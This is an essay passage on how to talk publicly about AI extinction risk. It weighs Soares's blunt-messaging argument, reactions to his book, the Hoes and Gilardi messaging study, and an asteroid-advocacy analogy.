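In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one commenter objected that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched to supporting it. The commenter also thought that opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that, as far as he remembered, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. Others pointed out that many worried people put the chance of catastrophe nearer 25% than 90% and fear that a badly designed halt could make things worse, so for them speaking plainly would mean saying that.

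Soares's evidence is the response to his book before it came out. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised it in private, and few of the celebrities they emailed replied. These responses show that some serious people aren't put off by blunt talk of extinction, but they don't show that it works better than modest talk, because nobody asked the same people to endorse a milder book.

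Few published studies test the messages themselves. Hoes and Gilardi found that talk of catastrophe does not distract people from present harms, which removes one argument for keeping quiet. But they did not compare a blunt warning with a modest one from the same speaker, or measure whether people thought the speaker was credible. Researchers could test this with legislators' staff as well as voters, by giving them two versions of a bill that contain the same rules but explain their purpose differently.

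Asteroid researchers said openly that an impact could kill more than a billion people, and asked for telescopes. This did not look suspicious, because finding the asteroids was plainly the first step. Advocates who fear extinction from AI can be equally open and still ask only for independent investigations of incidents, as long as they explain what the investigations would show and what governments should do if the findings are bad.
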